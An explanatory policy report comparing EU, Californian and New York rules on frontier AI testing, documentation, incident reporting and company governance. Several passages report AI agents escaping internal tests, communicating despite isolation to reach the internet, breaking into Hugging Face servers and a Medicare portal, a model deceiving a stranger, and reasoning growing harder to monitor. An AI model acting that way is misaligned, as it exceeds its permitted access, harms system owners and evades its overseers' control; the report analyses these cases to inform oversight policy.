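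Review before release could also allow favouritism. A bank with early access to a model that finds software flaws can repair its systems weeks before its competitors. The Center for American Progress points out that a president could also hold back one developer's model while a rival's went on sale. This suspicion is plausible because the administration had been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February over military use of the company's models. Transformer suspected that the June action was part of that fight.

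The public evidence is mixed. Anthropic's model did have a jailbreak, and officials lifted the controls after less than three weeks and restricted OpenAI's model too. But FAR.AI's July tests found Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro much easier to jailbreak than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and there is no public record of similar restrictions on Grok or Gemini.

That difference may have an innocent explanation. Grok and Gemini may have been less capable of serious hacking, which would make a cheap jailbreak less dangerous. Government pressure may also be one reason the other two were so well protected by July. Published criteria would let outsiders check whether officials had treated the four companies alike. Without them, officials can be accused of favouring or punishing a company even when their decision is completely fair.

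### Dangers beyond hacking

The order's benchmark measures only cyber capability, so it leaves out three of the four risks specified in the EU's Code: CBRN weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The framework reportedly refers to "national security risks", which may include some of these, but the order provides no benchmark for deciding when a model has passed a threshold for them.

CAISI's separate agreements fill part of this gap, since they cover national security risks in general. In October, the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark it made with CAISI to help agencies judge models' risks in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described it as the first from the partnership. But a worrying score on DualChem would not make a model a covered frontier model under the order.

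Loss of control is harder to fit into the scheme, because the danger can arise before anyone plans a release. If companies submit models only when they are almost ready for release, a model could escape during months of internal use before the government's review begins. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and gained unauthorised access to the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Protect Democracy cites the incident to argue that independent evaluators need to know whether the government tests for this kind of failure.

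## What developers must write down, and who may read it

The American review can end without any public record of what the testers found. European and state laws rely much more on documents that the developer writes. How much the developer must include depends on who will read them.

| Document | Who writes it | Who reads it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation | Providers of general-purpose models, except many open-source ones | AI Office and national authorities, on request | From release, kept up to date |
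| EU information for companies that build on the model | The same providers | Companies that intend to use the model in their own systems | From release, kept up to date |
| EU summary of training data | All providers of general-purpose models | The public | From release |
| Model Report | Signatories of the Code's safety chapter | AI Office | By release, or up to 15 business days later on certain conditions |
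| Transparency report | Frontier developers, in California and New York | The public | By release |
| Internal-use summary | Large frontier developers, in both states | A state office | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |

### The basic file for every general-purpose model

The European Commission's official text of the AI Act's *Article 53* requires a provider to record how it trained and tested its model and what its evaluations found. *Annex XI*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the minimum contents of this record, which vary with "the size and risk profile of the model". They include the tasks the model should perform, its architecture and number of parameters, the training process and data, and the computing power and energy used in training. The Commission can prescribe measurement methods so that companies' figures are comparable.

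The Transparency chapter of the Code, which the European Commission (2025) published alongside the safety chapter, helps companies meet this duty and includes a form. Models with systemic risk require more documentation. Under Measure 10.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the company must keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its evaluations, its safeguards and how it fits into larger systems. It must retain these for at least 10 years after release and give them to the AI Office on request.

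The company must also keep track of its key decisions and why it considered a particular method state of the art. It can leave this material scattered across emails and meeting notes until the office asks for it. But the 10-year rule appears before this passage and doesn't clearly apply to it, so someone investigating a disaster in 2035 might find a full description of a 2027 test but no record of why the company chose it over a harder one.

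Companies that build products on a model get a different set of facts, which the European Commission's *Annex XII* lists. A firm that makes appointment software for hospitals would learn what the model is for, what its licence and usage policy allow, how much text it can take in and how it connects to other software. It would also learn how many parameters the model has and where its training data came from, subject to trade secret protection.

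Annex XII of the EU AI Act does not list dangerous-capability test results among the information that a model's provider must give to firms building on the model. However, Article 53 requires that information to give these firms a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. If a model with access to email sometimes sends messages that nobody approved, the provider should probably tell a firm that uses the model in software for a hospital, even though the annex doesn't mention this behavior.

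Providers must publish a summary of the content used for training, using the AI Office's template. This applies even to open-source providers that are exempt from the other documentation.

### Inside the Model Report

The Model Report contains far more about risk than any of these documents. Only companies that signed the Code's safety chapter have promised to write one. Other companies must still keep the technical documentation and show the Commission how they comply.

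Under Measure 7.1, the company describes the model's architecture, training, abilities and tendencies, and how these differ from those of its earlier models. It also describes which versions it will offer and how people will use the model, including any use in building, supervising or testing other models.

The company then describes how it intends the model to behave, including the principles it should follow, which instructions take priority and which topics it should refuse. The company also provides the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything. This information helps the AI Office tell whether a bad answer, such as an explanation of how to make a nerve agent, resulted from a failed safeguard or from the company never intending the model to refuse the topic.

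Under Measure 7.2, the company must justify its decision to go ahead, including its safety margin. The company in the earlier example added 18 points to its model's laboratory score to allow for past errors and better tools. The AI Office should be able to follow this reasoning in the report and dispute the 18 points if they look too low.

The company must also identify foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. For example, if the justification assumes that a jailbreak costs at least $10,000, the company could list the discovery of a cheaper one. The office then has specific changes to watch for after release, and the company would find it harder to claim later that such a change didn't matter.

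Measure 7.3 covers most of the evidence. The company must provide all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and explain how it ran and scored each test, how it elicited the model's abilities and how the scores compare with those of people. It must also describe the limitations of its safeguards. Finally, it must compare the risk from the model with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model, so that a reader can see how much the decision depends on the safeguards.

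For each relevant evaluation, the company provides at least five random samples of what the model received and produced. These let the office check whether a score means what the company thinks it means. Suppose a model refused 10% of the tasks in a hacking test, which lowered its score. The chance that five random samples include no refusal is

0.9^5 ≈ 0.59

or 59%. The office would need 29 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Five are enough to reveal a test that went wrong most of the time, but not an occasional fault. The office can ask for more, though it has to suspect a problem first or ask routinely.

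The report must also describe the company's Security Goal and the measures that protect the model's weights. The company also outlines how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, how future models may differ and what new safeguards it intends to add. The Code allows for changes to these plans, so dropping one does not by itself break a commitment.

Measure 7.4 also requires any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. The company must explain why it chose an evaluator, or why it qualified for an exemption from using one. It must also describe the access and resources that outside testers received, unless the testers give the office this information directly. The regulator would therefore know if an evaluator had been given only one week with a heavily filtered model, even if the evaluator's conclusions were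 reassuring.

Measure 7.5 covers discoveries that could also change the risk from other models, such as a much more efficient architecture, a new way to train a model across distant computers, or written reasoning that people find harder to understand. OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor is this kind of information. The AI Office can learn from such a report that a method of supervision may be growing less useful across the industry.

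### Delivered by release, or three weeks later

The company must give the AI Office access to the Model Report, through a public link or a secure channel, by the time it puts the model on the market. The Code gives the office no right to read the report before then, so the office can receive several hundred pages on the day of the launch.

A company can deliver the report up to 15 business days late if it promptly provides an interim version and the office believes it is acting in good faith. The provider in the earlier timetable, which released its model on Monday 26 April 2027, could therefore deliver its full report as late as 17 May, or slightly later with public holidays. Until then, the office would have the reasons for proceeding and the information on wider changes in risk, but might not have the test results, the samples or the description of the safeguards.

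This makes the report better suited to holding a company to account than to preventing a bad release.

The office receives the report without redactions, unless national security laws require them. Because of that exception, an American developer that learned its model's result on the classified US cyber benchmark might be unable to share the result with the office. The report would then lack some of the best evidence on one of the Code's four specified risks.

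The public may see very little of this. Measure 10.2 requires a company to publish a summary of the report only if, and to the extent, necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary includes high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, but the company can remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken its protections. It doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe or safer.

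### California's public list

California starts from the opposite end, with a document that anyone can read. According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. It has to include:

- the developer's website and a way for people to contact it;
- the model's release date;
- the languages and types of output it supports;
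- its intended uses, and any general restrictions or conditions on using it.

This information could fit on one page and would not show whether the model is dangerous. A large frontier developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its framework for that model. It can put everything in a system card or model card, as the industry usually calls a document that describes a model and its tests.

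Making a model available to a third party for use counts as release, so a launch limited to a few trusted customers would trigger the duty to report, but giving the model to a laboratory mainly for evaluation would not. Each company describes in its own framework how it decides whether an updated model has changed enough to need a new report. A company that improves its model every few weeks therefore has a lot of control over how often it reports.

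The statute sets no minimum length or level of detail for the summaries. Developers don't have to report how many times the testers ran each task, how much computing they allowed or whether they removed the safeguards. In its analysis, the California State Assembly described the bill as taking a "very light-touch approach", and the final list fits that description. The law encourages developers to match or exceed industry best practice, but doesn't require it.

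A company may redact the report where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as it can without revealing what it is protecting, and keep the original text for five years. A reader who sees a redaction labelled "laboratory protocol, removed for public safety" at least learns that the company tested something, but a reader gets no such sign if the company leaves the test out of its summary altogether.

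### Models that the public never gets

A transparency report does not cover a model that stays inside the company. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) points out that companies often run more advanced models internally than they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Most of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers in July were copies of an unreleased research model. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate and worked together to reach the internet.

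California requires large frontier developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule if they notify the office in writing. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and only staff with a specific need to know may read them.

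The phrase "any assessment" leaves a gap, because a company that assesses less has less to summarise. The company's duty to follow its own framework partly closes this gap. If the framework requires a review before every major internal use, the state office could notice that a quarter has passed without one. But the office would have little to compare the summary with if the framework only requires reviews of internal risk "as appropriate".

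The statute also doesn't require a list of the internal models. A company could report accurately on one model while another that it had not yet assessed was writing code across its whole network. A sensible official would ask whether there were other models, but the summary itself might not show that the second one exists.

### Where New York differs

New York's transparency report has the same required contents and redaction rules as California's, so a company can use one system card for both states. This was much of the purpose of New York's amendments. In *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the law firm Morrison Foerster expects the closer match to make it somewhat easier to comply in several states.

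New York's amended act, State Senate bill *S. 8828*, still differs from California's law in several ways. For example, a large developer in New York can depart from the three-month schedule for internal-use summaries only if the state office agrees, while California lets the developer set a different schedule as long as it is reasonable. A developer about to begin a risky internal project therefore has more room to delay in California, although it would probably follow the stricter schedule in both states.

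New York's office may also pass the summaries to other government bodies. California's statute expressly allows officials to share incident reports and whistleblowers' reports, but its sharing clause doesn't mention internal-use summaries. Narayan argues that New York could use an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel to other states. A state with two technical staff could then benefit from what New York's specialists had learned, but each additional recipient would add a risk of leaks.

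Finally, a large developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, and renew it at least every two years. The statement identifies the company, its addresses, its contacts and its major owners. A privately held company must list everyone who holds a stake of 5% or more, or held one in the previous five years. The statement helps officials find the right person quickly but includes nothing about a model's risks. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that registration had opened and companies had to register by 1 January 2027.

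### One system card against both lists

An invented system card shows how much these lists leave for a reader to guess. Suppose a large developer that has signed the Code releases a model in October 2026 and publishes a card the same day. The card contains all the basic items on California's list. It also contains these statements about risk:

- The company tested the model for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks under its framework and judged all three acceptable.
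- The model solved 24 of 60 cyber tasks, or 40%. The company's next tier begins at 60%.
- An outside laboratory spent two weeks testing for biological risk.
- The company's filters block most dangerous requests.

| Subject | In the card | California's list | The Code's Model Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact details, release date, languages, output types, uses and restrictions | All present | Satisfied | Covers use and versions in more depth |
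| Assessments and results | Three risks, one score | Probably satisfied for cyber; thin for the other two | Incomplete: all relevant results needed, and nothing on manipulation |
| Outside testers | Two weeks, one risk | Satisfied | Incomplete: access, resources and any available report needed |
| Other steps under the framework | Nothing | Omitted | No identical item |
| Elicitation and scoring | Nothing | Not required | Omitted |
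| Random samples | Nothing | Not required | Omitted |
| Limits of the safeguards | "Most" requests blocked | Not required | Omitted |
| Safety margin, and conditions that would undo the decision | Nothing | Not required | Omitted |
| Security and plans for six months | Nothing | Not required | Omitted |

The card comes close to meeting California's requirements. The company could fix the clearest omission by adding a paragraph on the other steps it took, such as a review by its safety committee. It should also give results for biological and loss-of-control risks, because the card gives only the conclusion "acceptable".

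The card omits many items the Code requires, but this is not evidence of a breach, because the company may have given the AI Office a complete Model Report on the day of release. An outsider cannot tell from the card whether it did, whether the laboratory agreed with the company, or whether the laboratory had access to a version without safeguards.

The cyber score is the most important thing a reader can't judge. Suppose the company published a score of 40% from a test that gave the model one attempt at each task, but also ran a test with ten attempts, in which the model solved 39 of the 60 tasks, or 65%. The second score is above the tier's threshold. The AI Office should see both scores, because the Code requires all relevant results. A customer in California would see only the 40% and conclude that the model was well below the threshold.

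Whether the company had misled anyone would depend on how its framework defined the tier. If the definition was based on a single attempt, 40% would be the right figure to compare with it, though an incomplete account of the danger. If it was based on what a persistent attacker could achieve, leaving out the 65% figure could make the statement misleading and the release a breach.

Actual disclosures can be more informative than this card. OpenAI, for example, explained in its disclosure how it had scored GPT-6 Astra's refusals. A company can explain such a choice in one sentence, and without that explanation readers can't compare its score with a competitor's.

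### What researchers found when they scored the documents

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how each company built its main model, what the model could do, and how people used it. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Without IBM, the average would have been about 36.

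Some of the fall may come from changes in the study. The researchers replaced many indicators in 2025 and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. They also had to collect the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and Mistral, whereas in 2024 every company submitted a report. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025, even though it was among the three highest scorers.

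The index measures much more than safety, including data, labour and environmental effects, so a low score doesn't prove that a company's risk assessment is poor. It found that companies usually published evaluation results, but often gave too little detail for outsiders to reproduce the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers can't rule out that the models had memorised the answers.

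*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found a similar imbalance in 100 model cards. Technical categories of information appeared in more than 90% of the cards, while safety-critical ones often appeared in fewer than half. Among recent documents from five leading developers, OpenAI's GPT-5 document had the most extensive safety sections, with outside red teaming and tests for biological risk, hacking and deception. Meta's Llama 4 document emphasized environmental footprint and the company's adaptation of the model more.

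*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, 2025) examined ten model cards and a larger set of ethical guidelines, documentation frameworks and earlier studies. The cards focused on capabilities and reliability and tended to overlook fairness, user autonomy and whether people could understand the model's decisions. Ten cards are too few to describe a whole industry, but the pattern is plausible because companies write these documents partly to attract customers.

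Checking whether a document mentions a topic is a crude way to judge it. The invented card above would get credit for cyber testing, although it leaves out the facts needed to interpret the score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) offers a more demanding method for judging reports of chemical and biological evaluations. Its authors combined an earlier checklist with their own judgement of what readers need, then revised the result with advice from specialists. A report gets one point for each criterion it meets, half a point for each it partly meets, and none for those it fails.

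A follow-up paper, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), applied the standard to three frontier developers' reports from spring 2025. The developers had written these reports before the standard existed, so the comparison was meant to identify useful improvements and learn which recommendations were hard to follow, more than to catch violations.

All these studies describe documents from before California's law took effect and before the AI Office could enforce the EU's rules, so they show what companies disclosed when they had more choice. Wan and colleagues found that signatories of the Code scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they published more about matters such as usage policies. This doesn't show that signing made them more open, since companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

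*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matches passages in companies' public documents to the safety measures in the Code's third draft. A match can show that a measure has a precedent in the industry, which weakens a claim that nobody could comply with it. But the passages are only companies' descriptions of what they do, so the AI Office would still have to check the underlying records.

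### How much should the public see?

A Model Report contains some things that should stay confidential. Random samples from a biological test could include a working protocol. A frank account of a filter's weaknesses would help people get past it, and a description of how a company guards its weights would help someone steal them. If companies had to publish all this, they would have good reason to write less down, and the regulator would lose information too.

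Protecting trade secrets is a weaker but still serious reason for secrecy. A company that published a cheaper way to train models could lose a valuable lead, and competitors could take advantage of knowing its plans for the next six months. The AI Office can receive both the method and the plans because the AI Act requires it to protect confidential information. IBM's score of 95 suggests that a company can disclose a lot and stay in business, although a developer racing to build the most capable model may have more to lose.

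Much of what the public documents leave out is neither dangerous nor commercially valuable. A company can publish how many attempts it allowed, how many tokens it spent, whether the testers used a version without safeguards, and the margin of error, without revealing any test questions. If a company disclosed that a model failed 20 trials with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, an independent researcher could see that the result was weak, while a criminal would learn little of use.

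Publishing the details also lets experts outside the regulator scrutinize the evaluations. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* argues that fuller reporting would let a range of experts suggest better methods. A virologist might notice that a test skips the hardest step in making a virus, and a statistician might notice that the sample is too small. A confidential report gets this scrutiny only if the AI Office employs such experts or asks them for help.

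Companies are unlikely to provide this detail without pressure. Wan and colleagues scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and all five landed in the middle of the index. The researchers suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. A state that wanted better reports could also require the number of trials, the computing budget and the version tested. Developers already have this information, so reporting it would take almost no effort.

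Regulators could also publish some of what they learn from confidential reports. The AI Office might announce how many companies had used outside evaluators, or the typical budget for a cyber test. But the Code's drafters expected only 5 to 15 companies to have these duties. With so few, readers might work out which company had the smallest budget, so the office would have to either keep its figures vague or risk identifying a company.

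## Reporting incidents and reassessing a released model

The Model Report and the states' transparency reports describe a model at release, but they can go out of date within weeks. Customers connect the model to new tools, the company may train it further, and attackers share methods that work. As computing gets cheaper, attackers can also run the model for longer, and longer runs made a large difference in the UK institute's cyber tests.

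A model can also become more dangerous just by gaining users. Suppose an agent does something harmful once in every million tasks. Testers who run 3,000 tasks have a 0.3% chance of seeing it. If customers give the agent 10 million tasks a day, the harm will occur about 10 times a day.

### What triggers a new assessment

Measure 3.5 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires companies to monitor a model from its release until they stop offering it. Suggested methods include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding flaws, privacy-preserving analysis of logs, and searches of forums and known malware. A company must also monitor the model in any of its own products that use it. When people have downloaded a model, the company has no logs of their use and depends mostly on what others report or publish.

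Under Measure 1.2, the company also runs lighter tests at the trigger points set in its framework, such as every few months or whenever it gives the model a new tool. If these tests, the monitoring or an incident reveals a problem, the company must examine the risk more closely or repeat the full assessment.

Measure 7.6 requires a full assessment and an updated Model Report when the company has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its case for accepting the risk. The Code gives these examples:

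- One of the conditions that the company said would undo its justification has occurred.
- The model's abilities, tendencies or access to tools have changed materially, for instance through further training or more computing time.
- People are using the model, or building it into products, in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- New evidence or better testing methods suggest that the original assessment was materially wrong.

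A company may therefore have to reassess an unchanged model if a competitor's similar model causes an accident or a researcher publishes a better test.

If a company's deliberate change triggers the update, the company must finish the assessment and the report before it offers the change to customers. For example, a company that wants to let its model control users' computers has to test that first. If it discovers that customers have already connected the model to their computers, it has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish the assessment and the report. The difference is sensible, because the company can postpone its own launch but not use that has already begun. The Code sets no outer limit on what is reasonable.

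Because a company could make many small changes, none of them material by itself, it must also update the report at least every six months for any model among its most capable on the market. The provider in the earlier timetable, which released its model on 26 April 2027, would have to update its report by 26 October. A company can skip an update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer for every systemic risk. An older model can drop off the six-month schedule when its successor arrives, even if most customers still use the older one, but the other triggers still apply to it.

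California and New York have no comparable list of triggers. Their laws require a developer to publish a new transparency report when it releases a substantially modified model, but not when customers find a dangerous new use for an unchanged one. In that case, a large developer has to reassess the model only if it committed to do so in its own framework.

### When the clock starts

Some changes are discovered only after an incident, which the developer must report to the authorities by a set deadline. The table compares these deadlines. The New York entries come from the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) and apply from 1 January 2027.

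| Rule | Event | Deadline | What starts the clock | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Awareness of the model's involvement | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| The Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of weights | 5 days | The same | The same |
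| The Code | A death | 10 days | The same | The same |
| The Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU fundamental-rights law | 15 days | The same | The same |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Discovery of the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | A determination that it occurred, or facts that support a reasonable belief | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
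| Both states | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | Discovery of the danger | An appropriate authority, such as the police |

The Code's deadlines also apply when a company only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm. The first report can have gaps, as long as the company records them. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident. It sends a final report, including a root cause analysis, within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

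According to ZwillGen, SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, included a 72-hour reporting window that SB 53 left out. SB 53's deadline is much longer, but New York adopted the 72-hour limit, with wording that prevents a company from gaining time by delaying a formal finding.

Suppose an agent escapes from a company's internal test and permanently disables a hospital's network, and a patient dies. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, the company's engineers find strong evidence that their agent was responsible. They prove it on Friday. Under the Code, the first report is due on Wednesday 3 March. New York's deadline is 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March. California's is 16 March if the company "discovered" the incident on Monday, or 20 March if it did so on Friday. If the agent is still in the network and other patients are in danger, both states require a warning within 24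 hours.

None of these reporting periods starts until the developer notices something, so a company that monitors its models badly gets more time to report. The Code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to look for incidents in sources such as police reports, news stories and social media, and to tell customers how to report them. In both American states, members of the public can also report an incident directly to the state.

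### Which events count

California's term "critical safety incident", in AGORA's copy of SB 53, covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

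A developer that loses control of a model without anyone getting hurt therefore has to report it only if the model used deception and the catastrophic risk rose materially. The theft of a model's weights does not have to be reported until someone is injured, whereas the Code would normally require a report within five days.

New York's law copies California's definition, so it has the same gaps. This supports the view in *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, that California's choices in implementing its law have consequences well beyond the state.

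The Code has no separate category for loss of control either. A signatory reports it if it leads to one of the listed harms, such as a cyberattack. But the AI Act's definitions prevail over the Code's, and the Act defines a serious incident by its results: death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law. It does not list cyberattacks, so a company could argue that a cyberattack with none of these results is not a serious incident. The AI Office could reply that the Code, which the company chose to sign, names cyberattacks.

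According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the questions that the Code leaves unanswered include the criteria for reporting serious incidents. In September 2025 the European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on incidents, but the guidance covers only high-risk AI systems and expressly excludes the separate duty for general-purpose models.

### The Medicare breach

These gaps matter for a June 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents the government gave to parliament.

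Someone had asked the agent to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. Then, at about 4 or 5 a.m. Canberra time on 19 June (18 June in California), it broke into Medicare's statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. The agent was an internal model without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) confirms that the access happened during internal training and evaluation.

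OpenAI did not notice the Medicare breach for weeks. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, the company reviewed billions of earlier runs, and by 12 August its security team had documented the breach. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal. The email said the agent had run commands on the server, read parts of internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or passwords.

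The warning therefore came 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI knew about it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said this took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June*).

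Whether any rule required OpenAI to report sooner depends on legal interpretation. The strongest argument that one did rests on the Code, which OpenAI has signed. If the breach was a serious cyberattack and OpenAI became aware of it on 12 August, its first report to the AI Office was due by 17 August. The Commission's enforcement powers had taken effect two weeks earlier.

OpenAI would have at least three defences. It could argue that the break-in was not serious because it involved no patient data and caused no lasting damage. It could also argue that the Code did not cover the model. The Code applies throughout a model's life, including development, so this argument would be weak if the agent ran on an early version of a model OpenAI sells in Europe, but much stronger if OpenAI never meant to sell the model there. Finally, it could argue that the harm occurred in Australia. The Code doesn't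 require the victims of a cyberattack to be European, but EU law defines systemic risk partly by its impact on the EU market, and a break-in at an Australian statistics portal may not have affected that market.

The breach probably wasn't a critical safety incident under California's law. Nobody died or was injured, the damage was nowhere near $1 billion, and the public accounts do not describe the agent deceiving OpenAI. The law was in force, and its reporting duty does not depend on where the harm occurs, so if the breach had been a critical safety incident, a report would have been due by 27 August.

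New York's law was not yet in force. If the same thing happened in 2027, the 72-hour deadline would have little effect, because New York defines an incident the same way California does. The New York State Senate's text also limits the law to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, so whether the law applied would depend on where the model runs rather than where the victim is.

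The breach's location mainly affects who is told about it. The developer would have reported it to EU officials under the Code and to state officials under California's law, but neither expressly requires a developer to tell a foreign government that an agent has broken into that government's website. Australia had no dedicated AI safety law, though its government plans to introduce one in 2027.

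### Should developers have to report more?

California's definition also failed to cover the Hugging Face break-in. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called this a mistake. OpenAI had opposed the law, but by 24 August the company was asking California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). By then OpenAI's security team had known about the Medicare breach for at least 12 days, and Australia still had not heard about it.

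A state can act without an incident report. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reported that California's Attorney General sued OpenAI in November, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to the Hugging Face hack. But unlike a lawsuit, which comes after an incident is public, a report can reveal an incident that nobody outside the company knows about.

Near misses are harder to learn about. The Code defines a near miss as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not. A signatory must consider near misses when it assesses risk, but it has no deadline for reporting a near miss on its own. The AI Office may hear about a near miss in an updated Model Report, if the near miss undermines the case for a model on the market, or as background in a report on a later serious incident. Even if the Medicare breach was only a near miss, it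 could have required OpenAI to reassess any similar model it was selling in Europe.

Neither state requires developers to report near misses. An event during testing can count as an incident in both states, but most will not meet the definition. Both states' reporting forms must ask whether an incident involved internal use. The UK institute's July test probably would not have met the definition either, since the model deceived a stranger rather than its developer and nobody was hurt.

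The argument for wider reporting is that small failures are often early warnings of large ones. Airlines and pilots have reported near misses for decades so that regulators can fix hazards before they kill anyone. If OpenAI had noticed the June breach and tightened its internal tests, it might have prevented the one at Hugging Face a month later. If it had reported the breach, other developers could also have searched their own logs for similar behaviour. Anyone else could have found the flaw in the Medicare portal while OpenAI finished its investigation.

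One objection is that regulators would get too many reports. If one in a million test runs includes a blocked attempt to reach something off limits, a company with a billion runs would have 1,000 near misses to report, and 15 such companies would have 15,000. Officials could easily overlook the few that mattered. Early reports are also often wrong, and a leaked one could show criminals an unfixed flaw.

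A broad duty might even discourage companies from looking for incidents, because a company that expects a penalty for whatever it finds has a reason not to search. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its old records. The Code addresses this fear by recognising that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and both states exempt incident reports from public records requests. These protections help, but a regulator can still use a report to open an investigation.

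The objections to making companies report every near miss individually are strong, but they are weak when applied to cases where a model actually gets into someone else's system without permission. Such cases should be rare enough to handle and clear enough to define. Companies should have to report them whether or not the model found patient records. For blocked attempts, companies could report the total number every few months, with details of the most worrying ones.

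The owner of the system also needs a warning, usually before the regulator does, because only the owner can fix the vulnerability. Governments need to do some preparation to receive these warnings. OpenAI's email went to an inbox that staff checked once a day, and the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office.

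## Responsibility inside the company and enforcement by the state

OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for at least 29 days before it warned Australia. A company can easily delay a warning that long if nobody is responsible for deciding when to send it. Commitment 8 of the Code is meant to prevent this by requiring signatories to assign responsibility for systemic risk at every level, from the board to the teams that build the models.

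### Who answers for what

Measure 8.1 sets out four roles. The Code presumes that a company has met the measure if it fills them in the following way, as appropriate for its risks:

| Role | Task | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee or another suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or product development, and managers under them |
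| Support and monitoring | Help the owners, check their work and carry out risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or product development |
| Assurance | Tell the board or independent body whether the company's processes are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside auditors where appropriate |

Suppose an agent breaks into a hospital's network during an internal test. The head of research is responsible for the risk and must organise the response. The risk officer examines why the earlier assessment missed the danger. Internal audit checks whether the process works and reports to the board committee, which can question everyone involved.

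The head of research is responsible for the risk, despite probably wanting the model finished, because that person controls the engineers and the schedule and can stop a test within minutes. If the risk officer were responsible instead, engineers could treat safety as another department's problem.

The separation between the two jobs is fairly weak. A risk officer can't also run product development, but both executives may answer to the same chief executive and own shares that rise after a successful launch. The Code does not give the risk officer a veto over a release. Measure 8.2 requires the company to give people in these roles appropriate staff, money, information and computing power, but it specifies no amounts. Measure 8.3 requires a "healthy risk culture" without setting numerical criteria, and its examples include letting staff challenge decisions and not rewarding them for taking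 excessive risks.

California and New York let each company set its internal structure in its framework, so a company needs an independent risk officer only if it commits to one there.

### Employees who report a danger

An employee may know about a risk that the company has not reported or is not required to report. Under the Code, signs of a healthy culture include telling workers about the company's whistleblower policy every year and not retaliating against workers who give authorities information about systemic risk, if they have reasonable grounds to believe it is true. These are only examples, so the EU's Whistleblower Directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, gives workers stronger protection.

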